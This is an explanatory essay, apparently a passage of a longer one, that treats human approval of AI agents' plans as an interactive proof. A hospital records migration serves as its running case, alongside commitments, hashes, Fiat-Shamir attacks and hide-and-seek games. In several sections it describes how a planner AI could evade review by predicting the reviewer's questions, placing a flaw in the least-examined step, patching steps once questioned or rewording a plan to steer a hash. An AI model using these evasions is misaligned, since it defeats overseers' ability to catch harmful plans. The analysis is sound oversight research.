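# Unpredictable questions and prior commitment in human review of AI plans

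## What does reviewing an AI's plan share with an interactive proof?

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and many of them write a plan first and wait for a person to approve it. This is already routine in software development. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. It is harder to tell whether users are rejecting the bad plans, because a plan can have hundreds of steps or depend on technical details that the reviewer has never worked with. A reviewer who cannot check everything in a plan can still ask questions about it.

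An interactive proof, which computer scientists have studied since 1985, is a protocol in which a weak verifier questions a powerful, untrusted prover to decide whether a claim is true. The theory requires that the prover settle on its claims before it learns the questions, and that it be unable to guess them in advance. In plan review, the planner, an AI that proposes a plan and answers questions about it, acts as the prover. The reviewer, a human who asks the questions and then accepts or rejects the plan, acts as the verifier. It is much less clear whether plan review meets the two conditions.

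### A hospital moves its records

Suppose a hospital is replacing its patient records software, and an AI has written a 100-step plan that starts on Friday evening and ends before the clinics open on Monday. Every step is fine except step 62, which copies drug allergies from the old system to the new one. It copies only the allergies that staff chose from a menu, so any that a nurse typed in by hand are missing from the new records. No error message appears. On Monday, a doctor opens the record of a patient with a typed-in penicillin allergy and sees no warning.

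The case is invented, but it closely resembles real ones. University Hospitals (2023), a health system in Cleveland, completed a switch of this kind over a weekend, with more than 5.6 million patient records. A hundred steps is a fairly low number for such a switch. Agee (2017), describing preparations for a similar change at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, wrote of "literally hundreds of unique steps", most of them within about 24 hours.

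The flaw is realistic too. *Electronic Health Record Transitions* (Bates and Ratwani, 2023) rates medications and allergies as the data that are difficult to transfer, and it describes mistakes that went undetected. One institution accidentally set a high default dose for an important opioid. At several others, hundreds of radiography orders or more went missing and nobody acted on them, a problem that is especially hard to spot when it affects only some orders. A failure at step 62 would be easy to miss in the same way. A hospital committee described in *Electronic medical record implementation in a large healthcare system* ranked errors in transferring drug-allergy data among the greatest risks of its own switch, and it set up double-checks by a physician, a nurse and a pharmacist.

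Studies of people overseeing AI agents give little reason to rely on a careful reading of all 100 steps. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in ways that were hidden. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it. In the three user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors in a long display of an agent's steps. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

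Those studies concern what an agent has already done, and there is less evidence about plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), in which people reviewed AI assistants' plans, suggests that participants may have overlooked some steps that were wrong but convincing.

Some flaws don't appear in the written plan at all. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in it. If step 62 reads "transfer allergy data", even a careful reader won't find the problem with the hand-typed entries unless someone asks how the transfer works.

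### Interactive proofs

Before 1985, theorists' formal notion of an easily checked proof was static. The prover writes out the whole argument and the verifier goes through it. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) added the kind of proof that can be "explained in class", where listeners interrupt at crucial points. They remarked that writing a proof down is harder than explaining it this way, partly because the writer has to answer all possible questions in advance. An AI that writes a 100-step plan likewise has to answer every question a reviewer might ask before the review begins.

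In their model, the prover has unlimited computing power, while the verifier must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim. The verifier can also toss coins, and it uses the results to form its challenges, which are the questions or random values that the prover must answer. An interactive proof must provide two guarantees: completeness and soundness. Completeness means that if the claim is true and the prover is honest, the verifier accepts with high probability. Soundness means that if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with only small probability, whatever the prover does. Soundness doesn't depend on trusting the prover or knowing how it works, because the verifier needs to trust only "the randomness of its own coin tosses".

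One of their protocols shows how this is possible, and a small example is enough to explain it. In arithmetic modulo 7, only the remainder after division by 7 counts, so squaring the numbers 1 to 6 gives only 1, 2 and 4. Suppose the prover claims, truthfully, that 3 is not a square. The verifier secretly picks a number *z* from 1 to 6 and tosses a coin. On heads it sends the prover *z*²; on tails it sends 3*z*². The prover must say which way the coin fell. Since *z*² is always 1, 2 or 4, and 3*z*² is always 3, 5 or 6, an honest prover gets it right every time.

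Now suppose the prover falsely claims that 2 is not a square. Whether the verifier sends *z*² or 2*z*², the result is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4, so the prover cannot tell from it how the coin landed. However clever it is, it can only guess, and it will be right half the time. Its chance of guessing correctly in all 20 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million. With the number 7, anyone could check the claim by hand. For very large numbers whose factors the verifier does not know, Goldwasser and colleagues knew of no efficient way for the verifier to check it alone, yet the verifier's side of the protocol still takes only some multiplication and a coin.

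László Babai independently devised a closely related system in the same year. Babai and Moran (1988) present it as a story about King Arthur, the verifier, who recognises the supernatural intellect of the wizard Merlin, the prover, but does not trust him. Goldwasser and colleagues let the verifier make private random choices, which the prover never sees or sees only after answering. Arthur's coin tosses are public, so Merlin sees each one as soon as Arthur makes it, but not before. Public tosses would ruin the game with squares, because a prover who saw the coin could always name the result. However, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), the journal version of their paper, reports a proof by Goldwasser and Michael Sipser that any claim provable with private coins can also be proved with public ones, using some other protocol. The verifier's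 choices therefore do not have to stay secret once made, as long as the prover cannot predict them.

### Commitments and hashes

A verifier learns little from its questions if the prover can change its claims to suit them. The standard way to prevent this is a commitment, a message that fixes a value now and can later be opened only to that value. It works like a sealed envelope on a table. Nobody can read what is inside (cryptographers call this property hiding), and the person who wrote it can no longer change it (binding).

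A hash gives much of the same effect by computation. It is a short fingerprint of a text, designed so that nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same fingerprint. If the hospital stores the plan's hash on Thursday, anyone can compute the hash of the plan presented on Friday and compare the two. If someone has rewritten step 62, the hashes will differ. Binding matters more than hiding in plan review, since the reviewer has to see the plan to question it.

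Work on AI oversight already uses the idea. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies how a weak verifier could check the work of a single powerful AI model. In one of its protocols, the prover first sends checksums, which are short values computed from the data it will later be questioned about. These serve as a weak form of commitment.

### From prover and verifier to planner and reviewer

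Applied to the hospital, the parts line up as follows.

| In an interactive proof | In the review of the hospital's plan |
|---|---|
| Prover | The planner, the AI that wrote the 100 steps |
| Verifier | The reviewer, a member of the hospital's staff who must approve them |
| Claim | "Every drug allergy in the old system will appear in the new one" |
| Challenge | "What does step 62 do with allergies that staff typed in by hand?" |
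| Completeness | The reviewer will probably approve a sound plan that the planner explains honestly |
| Soundness | The reviewer will seldom approve a plan with a flawed step, whatever the planner answers |
| Coin tosses | However the reviewer picks the next question |
| Commitment | A fixed copy of the plan, or its hash, on file before the first question |

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc formalized such a correspondence in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026). The prover is a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), and the verifier is a human who can ask only a limited number of rounds of questions. Given bounds on how often each check can go wrong, they proved limits on how often the whole review accepts a false claim or rejects a true one. They tested no human participants.

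The planner doesn't have to be malicious for this mapping to apply. Soundness covers every way a prover might behave, so it covers a planner that hides the flaw in step 62 as well as one that never noticed the flaw and defends the step in good faith. The reviewer may be unable to tell the two apart.

Completeness, which here means that good plans get approved, matters as much as soundness. A reviewer who rejected every plan would never let a flawed one through. But Bates and Ratwani advise hospitals to do almost anything to avoid postponing a switch, because by then the hospital has hired temporary workers and some vendors charge large penalties for delay. A hospital would soon abandon a method of questioning that stopped bad plans by stopping most plans.

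### Where the fit is loose

The 1985 verifier is a machine that carries out each check exactly as the protocol prescribes. A human reviewer may ask the right question about step 62, get an answer that exposes the flaw, and fail to see it. An experiment that Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers suggests that a long review may also wear the reviewer down. One permission prompt in each session carried a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. These figures are weak evidence of how often plan reviewers miss flaws, because approving single commands is duller than questioning a plan, and Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing those approvals with an automatic check.

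Zhang and colleagues model such slips by assigning each check a minimum probability that the human carries it out correctly. That minimum has to hold for every planner, including one whose answers are accurate but laid out in a way that makes them harder to check. An average success rate measured in a laboratory would not establish this minimum.

A second mismatch is that an interactive proof needs a statement that is either true or false, and "this plan is good" may be neither. Two competent managers could disagree about whether the plan leaves enough nurses on the wards on Saturday night, and no protocol will settle which of them is right. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, the users' standards of correctness were subjective and shifted as they went along. Zhang and colleagues exclude statements without a definite truth value from their model.

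A reviewer can break the vague claim into narrower ones. "Every drug allergy will appear in the new system" is specific enough to test, and a trial run on a copy of the records would largely settle it before the weekend. Hospitals already do something like this. Agee describes dress rehearsals at Vanderbilt, and nurses and other clinicians checking the imported data for accuracy. But even if the narrower claims are all true, they may not establish the one the hospital cares about.

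Even a definite claim can be hard to spot-check when it depends on many human judgments. Chen and colleagues obtain some of their guarantees only for what they call robust computations, whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgments they use is wrong. Judging the hospital's plan is far from robust if the plan is good only when all 100 steps are good and a person has to judge each step, because a single wrong judgment can then flip the verdict.

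The analogy is weakest in how reviewers choose their questions. A reviewer who picked steps at random would land on step 62 once in a hundred draws on average, and the planner could do nothing to change those odds. Human reviewers instead ask about the step that looks odd, or about whatever went wrong last time. A pharmacist might go straight to the allergies and do far better than chance, while a network engineer might ask 20 searching questions about backups and never get near allergies. Soundness requires a bound on the chance that a false claim passes, and nobody can calculate one for either reviewer. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a check as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it however the model answers. A question that simply follows from the conversation does not automatically qualify.

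A planner could also learn the pattern in a reviewer's habits. Babai and Moran note that because the verifier has to toss the coins, third parties find the outcome harder to accept. A hospital board that read the transcript later would see good questions and good answers, but couldn't tell whether the planner had predicted the questions.

How much of the theory still applies when a human reviewer replaces a coin-flipping verifier therefore depends on whether the planner can predict the reviewer's questions and whether the reviewer can hold the planner to one plan while asking them.

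## Why must the AI's answer be fixed before it knows the question?

The need for both conditions is clearest in a protocol where each condition concerns a single message. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991) contains such a protocol, which lets a prover show that two graphs are isomorphic. A graph here is a set of numbered points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic, or the same up to relabelling, if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. Such a renumbering is called a matching here.

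### Two graphs and a coin

Take two graphs with four points each. Graph A has the lines 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. Graph B has the lines 2–4, 4–1 and 1–3. Both are chains of four points, and one matching sends A's points 1, 2, 3 and 4 to B's points 2, 4, 1 and 3. With thousands of points, a matching can be hard to find, though it is always easy to check. The prover knows one and wants to convince the verifier without revealing it. Each round has four steps:

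1. The prover renumbers B at random and sends the verifier the result, a scrambled graph H.
2. The verifier tosses a coin, which names either A or B.
3. The prover sends a matching between that graph and H.
4. The verifier applies the matching and checks that the lines agree.

Suppose the prover randomly renumbers B's points 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 4, 3, 2 and 1. H then has the lines 3–1, 1–4 and 4–2. If the coin picks B, the prover sends that renumbering. If the coin picks A, the prover combines the renumbering with its secret matching and sends the result, which matches A's points 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 3, 1, 4 and 2. Either answer passes the check. The prover makes a fresh H for every round, because a verifier who had both answers for the same H could combine them and work out the secret matching.

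If B is instead a star, with the lines 1–2, 1–3 and 1–4, the prover's claim is false. One point of the star has three lines and no point of the chain does, so no renumbering can turn one into the other. H can be a scrambled chain or a scrambled star, but not both. Once the prover has sent H, it can answer at most one of the two possible questions, so the coin picks a question it can't answer at least half the time. Sending H fixes the prover's answers to both questions before the prover knows which one the verifier will ask.

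A prover who knows the coin flip in advance can pass every round with a false claim. It sends a scrambled chain when the coin will pick A and a scrambled star when the coin will pick B. The verifier carries out every check correctly and sees nothing wrong.

Goldreich and colleagues use this trick in their own proof to show that the protocol is zero-knowledge, meaning that the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. They describe a program, called the simulator, that produces the record of a conversation without access to the secret matching. The simulator guesses the verifier's coin flip, scrambles the corresponding graph, and runs the verifier to see which graph it names. It keeps the round if the guess was right and otherwise discards it and tries again, which takes two attempts per round on average. Goldreich and colleagues prove that, when the two graphs are the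 same, this record has exactly the same probabilities as the record of a real conversation.

If someone runs the same procedure on a chain and a star, with a verifier who tosses a fair coin, it still produces a record in which every check succeeds. A transcript is therefore not evidence by itself. To be convinced, a reader must know that the verifier tossed the coin after H arrived and that nobody deleted the failed rounds. The hospital board would likewise need to know when the planner first learned each question.

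### What a good guess is worth

A prover may be able to predict the coin better than chance but not perfectly. Let *g* be the probability that it guesses the coin correctly in a given round, regardless of earlier rounds. If its claim is false, it prepares H for the graph it expects and passes the round if it guessed correctly. It therefore passes all *n* rounds with probability *g*ⁿ.

| Chance of guessing each coin (*g*) | Chance that a false claim survives 20 rounds | Rounds needed to get below one in a million |
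|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about one in a million | 20 |
| 0.75 | 0.3% | 49 |
| 0.9 | 12% | 132 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 1,375 |
| 1 | 100% | no number is enough |

More rounds can make up for a prover that guesses the questions well, as long as it is sometimes wrong. Running 132 rounds instead of 20 is trivial for a machine, but probably not for a person questioning an AI about a hospital's records.

The formula also holds only if the prover's chance of guessing correctly is *g* in each round, regardless of earlier rounds. An average success rate can hide a failure of that condition. Suppose the prover can predict half of all verifiers perfectly and can only guess blindly against the rest. It guesses 75% of coins correctly on average, which would suggest a survival rate of 0.3% over 20 rounds. But it always fools the verifiers it can predict, so the true rate is about 50%. A single *g* also doesn't account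 for how unevenly people attend to the parts of a plan.

### Foreseeing a number instead of a coin

A blind guess at a coin flip is right half the time. In the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised in 1990, the verifier instead picks a number from a large set, so a blind guess is almost always wrong. But a prover who can predict the number can still get a false claim accepted.

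The arithmetic uses a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers that can be added, multiplied and divided by the usual rules. The remainders after division by 101 form a field with 101 elements, which is large enough for an example. Suppose the verifier wants to know the sum of *x* + 1 + *xy* over all four ways of setting *x* and *y* to 0 or 1. The sum is 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7. The verifier can add four terms without a prover, but with 40 variables there would be about a trillion terms.

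In the first round, the prover sums over *y* only and sends the verifier the remaining polynomial in *x*, 3*x* + 2. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 5, add up to the claimed total. Then the verifier picks a random field element *r*, and the prover must show that the polynomial it sent has the right value at *r*. This is a claim of the same kind with one variable fewer. After the last round, no variables are left, and the verifier can put the chosen numbers into the original formula and check the result itself.

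Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 26. It can't send 3*x* + 2, since 2 and 5 don't add up to 26, so it has to send a false polynomial. Two different linear polynomials agree at one point at most, so the prover will still have a false claim to defend for at least 100 of the 101 possible values of the random *r*.

If the prover foresees that *r* will be 10, it sends 2*x* + 12. The values at 0 and 1 are 12 and 14, which do add up to 26. At *x* = 10, both this false polynomial and the true one equal 32. The prover's next claim, that the remaining sum at *x* = 10 is 32, is therefore true, and the prover can follow the protocol honestly from there.

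A large field protects the verifier only if the verifier's choices are spread across it. If the verifier picked only numbers from 0 to 9, each equally often, this prover would have a one in ten chance of succeeding.

Sum-check is a building block of the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, which verifies the result of an entire computation. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (2025) puts the chance of a successful deception in GKR on the order of *D* log *S* / |*F*|, where *D* is the depth of the computation (the number of steps that must run in sequence), *S* is its total size and |*F*| is the number of elements in the field. For a depth of 1,000 and a size of a billion, *D* log *S* is about 30,000, so the chance is negligible in a field with 2¹²⁸ elements, provided that the verifier picks field elements uniformly at random.

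### Secret coins and public coins

Neither protocol requires the verifier to keep a secret. The verifier can toss the coin in front of the prover, as long as the prover has already sent H.

Goldreich and colleagues' protocol for the opposite claim, that two graphs are *not* the same, does need a secret, like the game with squares. The verifier secretly tosses *m* coins. For each coin, it sends the prover a scrambled copy of A or B, depending on how the coin fell, and the prover has to say which graph the copy came from. If the graphs differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, so it is right half the time and gets all *m* answers right with probability 2⁻ᵐ.

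Goldwasser and Sipser's theorem of 1986 guarantees that some other protocol can do the job with public coins. As Goldreich and colleagues state it, a proof that takes *Q* messages with private coins becomes one that takes at most *Q* + 2 with public coins. For graphs, the public version works by counting. The chain has 12 different renumbered versions and the star has 4, but only 2 renumberings leave the chain's lines unchanged, against 6 for the star. If the verifier counts pairs, each consisting of a renumbered version and a renumbering that leaves it unchanged, the chain and the star have 24 each. Two different graphs of this size therefore have 48 pairs between them, while two graphs that are the same share a single set of 24.

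The verifier now announces a random rule that sorts all possible pairs into 100 bins and names one bin at random. The prover has to produce a pair from that bin and show that the pair belongs to A or B. With 48 pairs to choose from, it can do this about 38% of the time. With 24, it can succeed only about 21% of the time, however clever it is, so a few hundred repetitions are enough to tell the two cases apart. The prover sees every choice the verifier makes but gains nothing from this, because A and B were fixed before the verifier chose the rule and the bin.

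The theorem has practical limits. Arnon and Rothblum (2021), in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, note that Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion increases the honest prover's running time by more than any polynomial factor. This would matter for a real AI, though not for a prover with unlimited computing power. The equivalence between private and public coins can also fail for very weak verifiers. *Finite State Verifiers with Both Private and Public Coins* reports that a constant number of private coins considerably enlarges what verifiers with fixed-size memory can verify. A human reviewer doesn't closely resemble either the theorem's verifier or a fixed-memory one, so it would be rash to conclude that secrecy is useless in plan review.

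Timing still matters when the coins are public. If the verifier announced all 20 coins of the first graph protocol after receiving only one scrambled graph, the prover could pass the other 19 rounds even if its claim were false. The verifier could safely announce the coins together only after collecting all 20 scrambled graphs. Similarly, a hospital could let the planner watch it draw the numbers of the steps it will examine, but only once it has the whole plan on file.

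### When the prover's own message sets the question

In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed replacing the live verifier by having the prover compute the challenge itself, as a hash of its own message. In the graph protocol, the prover would prepare all its scrambled graphs, hash them together with A and B, and use the result as the coin flips. Changing any of the graphs would change the flips, so the prover can't easily choose graphs to suit them. Anyone can recompute the hash later and check the proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025), blockchains, cloud computing and the key exchanges that protect web traffic use the technique.

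The prover does gain one advantage, because it can retry in private. It can choose the coins first, scramble the graphs to fit, as the simulator does, and check whether the hash produces those coins. If it doesn't, the prover can discard the attempt without anyone knowing. Against a live verifier who tosses 20 coins, the prover has about one chance in a million, but when the coins come from a hash, it can make a million attempts quickly. Designers therefore need far more than 20 coins. Quantum computers would speed up the search. *The Measure-and-Reprogram Technique 2.0* (2020) describes an attack in which *q* evaluations of the hash multiply the prover's chance of success by about *q*².

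Retries would be even easier in plan review. Suppose the hospital used the hash of the plan to select 10 of the 100 steps for inspection. A planner that wanted to protect step 62 could reword a harmless sentence elsewhere until the hash missed that step. The first wording would work 90% of the time. Even if the hash selected 90 steps, the planner would need only ten wordings on average. If the hospital filed the plan first and then drew the steps at random, rewording would not help the planner avoid inspection of step 62.

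The hash must also cover everything the prover could otherwise change. *VRMaaS* (2026) describes a prototype for verifying the work of reward models, which score the answers of other AI models during training. Before each challenge, the prototype hashes the full public statement and all the prover's earlier messages. If it left out one of these values, a prover could choose that value after seeing the challenge.

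In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found a way to prove false statements even when the prover commits to everything it should. Their attack on a Fiat–Shamir version of GKR works with any hash function. The statements are claims that a certain program, given some secret input, produces a certain output. The prover commits to the program and the input, and a hash then yields the challenge, which determines the point at which the verifier tests a polynomial that encodes the output.

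*Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) explains how the attack works. The attackers' program contains the hash function and receives its own fingerprint as part of the secret input, so it can compute the challenge the verifier will use. It then produces an output that differs from the claimed one but whose polynomial agrees with the claimed output's polynomial at the challenge point. The false claim passes the test, and the rest of the proof concerns a true claim. This is the same trick as in the 2*x* + 12 example, except that the program being checked now predicts the challenge.

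The prover kept its commitment, since it changed nothing after the challenge, but the program could predict the challenge. Pointcheval and Stern had proved in 1996 that Fiat–Shamir is secure if the hash behaves like a perfectly random function. As Arnon and Yogev point out, that proof assumes that the program has no access to the function. A real hash function is a short piece of code that any program can include.

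Experts disagree about how much this matters outside theory. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the situations it covers highly contrived and doesn't expect practical attacks to follow. Justin Thaler, interviewed by Quanta Magazine, was more worried in the near term about ordinary bugs. Ran Canetti thought the attack was probably serious, because complex code is hard to audit and someone could slip the malicious part in unnoticed. The attackers showed that they could hide it inside a program for any task. A homework-grading program, for example, would still give every student the right grade, but a student with wrong answers could use it to "prove" that they were correct. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on who writes the program. An attacker who has to use somebody else's program has little opportunity to cheat, but in plan review the planner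 writes the plan itself.

The attackers suggested accepting only programs too simple to compute the hash. Polyhedra, which offers a version of the proof system, quickly issued a patch based on this suggestion. Arnon and Yogev consider the restriction highly impractical, because hash functions are simple by design and proof systems exist to verify large programs. In their own version, the prover must solve a puzzle before it can compute the challenge. The puzzle depends on the prover's first message and takes more computation than the program can carry out, so the program can't work out the challenge. They proved this version secure for three-message protocols in an idealised model. The proof doesn't cover GKR, although the known attack on GKR no longer works in any obvious way.

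Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, extends the attack to proof systems in which a program first generates the statement that the prover must establish. Variants of two existing systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable. Fenzi also proves that computing the first challenge from the generated statement, instead of from the program that generates it, fixes the problem. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) covers only the interactive version of GKR, with challenges drawn uniformly and independently. It leaves out Fiat–Shamir, noting the 2025 attack. A random challenge from a live verifier therefore currently has firmer guarantees than one computed from the prover's own message.

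### Adapting and preparing

A prover with a false claim can cheat by adapting its claims after it sees the question, or by preparing for the question beforehand. In the first graph protocol, a prover who could swap H after seeing the coin would pass every round, even if the coin were random. A prover who knew the result of the coin flip beforehand would also pass every round, without swapping H. The protocol therefore needs both commitment, which prevents the swap, and a fair coin, which the prover can't predict.

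Plan review has both problems. Suppose the reviewer picks step 62 at random and asks how it handles typed-in allergies, which the step doesn't cover. If the plan wasn't locked beforehand, the planner can add the missing instruction on the spot and present it as what the step meant all along. The new step may be correct. But the reviewer also wanted to learn about the steps there was no time to ask about, and can't infer anything about them from a step the planner repaired in response to a question.

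Suppose the plan and its hash have been on file since Thursday, but the planner can predict from earlier reviews that this reviewer will ask about backups and staffing. It can write those steps carefully and answer every question about them truthfully. On Friday the hash will match, even though step 62 still leaves out the typed-in allergies.

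## How much protection is lost when questions are predictable?

A planner that expects questions about backups and staffing still risks being asked about something else. Calculating that risk requires knowing how likely each question is. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by having the reviewer draw questions at random, which makes their model a useful best case to compare with a predictable reviewer.

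### Random draws from a complete list

In the main example, an AI has drawn up a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. Before the dialogue begins, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet. For ten sessions the list has 100 entries. Ten of them concern whether a session's speakers and room are available, and the other 90 concern whether two sessions need the same room or speaker at once. The schedule and the list then stay fixed. In each round, the organiser draws one of the 100 requirements at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails.

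If a schedule with *J* requirements has a conflict, at least one requirement fails, so each draw selects a failing one with probability at least 1/*J*. The false-pass bound *q*, an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes one check, is therefore 1 − 1/*J*, or 0.99 for 100 requirements. This bound holds however the AI answers, because the organiser relies on the records and not on the AI's account of them. To allow for human mistakes, suppose the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability at least *c*. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*), which is 0.991 for 100 requirements and *c* = 0.9.

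The evidence value starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/(1 − *c*(1 − *q*)), or about 1.009 in this example. The organiser accepts the schedule once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim. If δ is 0.05, the value has to reach 20. If the organiser runs out of time first, they reject the schedule.

The evidence value behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets all of it each round that the next check will pass. When the claim is false, each bet wins at most 99.1% of the time and pays 1/0.991 times the stake, so the gambler never gains on average. The gambler's chance of reaching $20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, because otherwise the average result would exceed $1. The AI can adapt its answers to the organiser's earlier questions, but this doesn't improve its odds, because the next draw doesn't depend on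 the past. The chance of accepting a false claim is therefore at most δ, whatever strategy the AI uses.

With 100 requirements, δ = 0.05 and *c* = 0.9, the organiser needs 332 passed checks to get the guarantee. Even an organiser who never made a mistake would still need 299. Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker and, if the organiser made no mistakes, would show for certain whether the plan met them.

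Long reviews also make good schedules more likely to be rejected by mistake, because every round is another chance for error. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee that a sound schedule will pass applies only if every check is correct. At *c* = 0.9, the guaranteed chance of 332 correct checks in a row is less than one in a quadrillion. To guarantee that a sound schedule passes even 80% of the time, the organiser would have to get each check right more than 99.9% of the time.

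### Five small checks against one large one

Random checks work much better when each one can expose an error almost anywhere in the claim. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an AI claims that a matrix C, a 20-by-20 table of numbers, is the product of two other matrices, A and B. Multiplying A by B in full takes 15,600 additions and multiplications. In a quicker random test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977, the reviewer picks a list of 20 random zeros and ones, multiplies it by B, and then multiplies the result by A. The reviewer also multiplies the original list by C. If C is right, the two final lists match.

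Multiplying C by the list adds up the columns of C where the list has a one. If column 5 contains a mistake, switching the fifth digit of the list between zero and one adds or removes that mistake, so the results can agree for at most one of the two settings. Each test therefore catches a wrong C at least half the time, even if only one number in it is wrong. Five tests take 11,700 operations.

Zhang and colleagues want a review to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a right one at least 90% of the time. Their bounds show that five random tests meet both targets, accepting a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91.1% of the time. Doing the full multiplication once would leave no doubt if the reviewer made no mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues assume that a person gets it right only 93.8% of the time. The bound for accepting a wrong product is then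 6.2%, which misses the 5% target.

These reliability figures are illustrative assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them. If the full multiplication is half as taxing as assumed, it also meets both targets. The result also requires exactly five tests. With four, the bound on wrong products is too high, and with six, the guarantee for right ones falls below 90%.

Prediction would ruin this test as well. If the AI knew before writing C that the fifth digit would always be zero, it could fill column 5 with anything, because the test would never check that column.

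### A reviewer with habits

The hospital's plan is more like the conference schedule than the matrix product, since a flaw in step 62 may show up only when someone asks about step 62. Suppose the reviewer uses the 100 steps as the list of requirements, has time for 20 questions, and always spots a flaw when asking about the step that contains it. The reviewer can't use this list to find a step that the planner left out. The table below assumes that the planner knows the reviewer's habits and puts a single flaw in the step the reviewer is least likely to ask about.

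| Where the questions fall | Chance that one question hits the flawed step | Chance that 20 questions find the flaw | Questions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly on all 100 steps | 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 80% on 20 familiar steps, 20% on the other 80 | 0.25% | 5% | 1,197 |
| Only on the 20 familiar steps | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

A reviewer with the 80% habit would have found a flaw in one of the familiar steps 56% of the time. The planner's advantage comes entirely from putting the flaw outside those steps.

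Predictable habits reduce protection far less when nobody exploits them. If the flaw is an honest mistake that is equally likely to be in any step, the reviewer with the 80% habit finds it 15% of the time, against 18% for random questions. If half of all honest mistakes occur in the 20 familiar steps, perhaps because those steps are hard to get right, the same reviewer finds it 30% of the time. Experienced reviewers may therefore be right to follow their instincts when looking for ordinary errors, but if the planner has learned those instincts, the same questions protect them much less than random ones would.

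If developers reward a planner for plans that reviewers approve, the flaws that remain after training may be in the steps reviewers seldom ask about, because approval never depended on those steps. This can happen even if the planner isn't scheming.

### The least-examined step

In general, as in these examples, a planner that knows how likely each step is to be questioned, but not the actual questions, will put its flaw in the step least likely to be questioned. The reviewer's only protection is the probability that at least one question will concern that step, however thoroughly the questions cover the others.

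Twenty questions, each about one step, can cover at most 20 of the 100 steps. The steps' chances of being questioned therefore average at most 20%, and the lowest can't exceed that. The reviewer reaches 20% by drawing 20 different steps at random, which gives every step the same chance. (The 18% in the table is slightly lower because independent draws sometimes repeat a step.) If the reviewer favors some steps, the lowest chance falls below 20%.

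Game theorists call this kind of contest hide-and-seek, and John von Neumann analysed a version of it in 1953. Bahamondes and Dahan (2023), in *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection*, study a version in which the seeker can inspect several places at once, as when police search warehouses or officials recount votes. They prove that solving the game requires working out only how likely the seeker is to inspect each place and how many items the hider puts there on average. Any combinations of places that produce those numbers work equally well.

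*A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) describes a related game in which a searcher opens boxes one by one to find a hidden object quickly. If the boxes are all alike, the hider and the searcher both do best to choose at random, with every box equally likely. A searcher who always skipped one box would never find an object hidden there. The searcher can also arrange the boxes in a circle, pick a random starting point and go round, which works just as well as a completely random order. A reviewer could similarly draw one step at random and ask about that step and the next 19, returning to step 1 after step 100. Every step would still have a 20% chance of being checked, and neighbouring steps are probably easier to understand together. The planner could guess most of the questions after hearing the first, so this would work only if the plan could no longer be changed.

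Uniform choice is not the best defence when steps differ in how hard they are to check or how much harm a missed flaw would do. Suppose a question exposes a flaw 90% of the time in half of the steps, but only 45% of the time in the other half, where the technical details are harder to follow. With 20 uniformly drawn steps, the planner hides its flaw among the hard ones and the reviewer finds it 9% of the time. If the reviewer makes each hard step twice as likely to be drawn as each easy one, the chance rises to 12% wherever the flaw is. The reviewer should therefore ask more often about the steps that are harder to check, though reviewers may naturally do the opposite. A missed flaw in the allergy data is also worse than one in the colours of the login screen, so the login screen can safely get fewer questions.

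Zhang and colleagues let reviewers mix random questions with ones they choose themselves, but only the random share counts towards the guarantee. When 20% of the draws are random, the schedule with 100 requirements needs 1,663 passed checks instead of 332.

### When an error has to show up in many places

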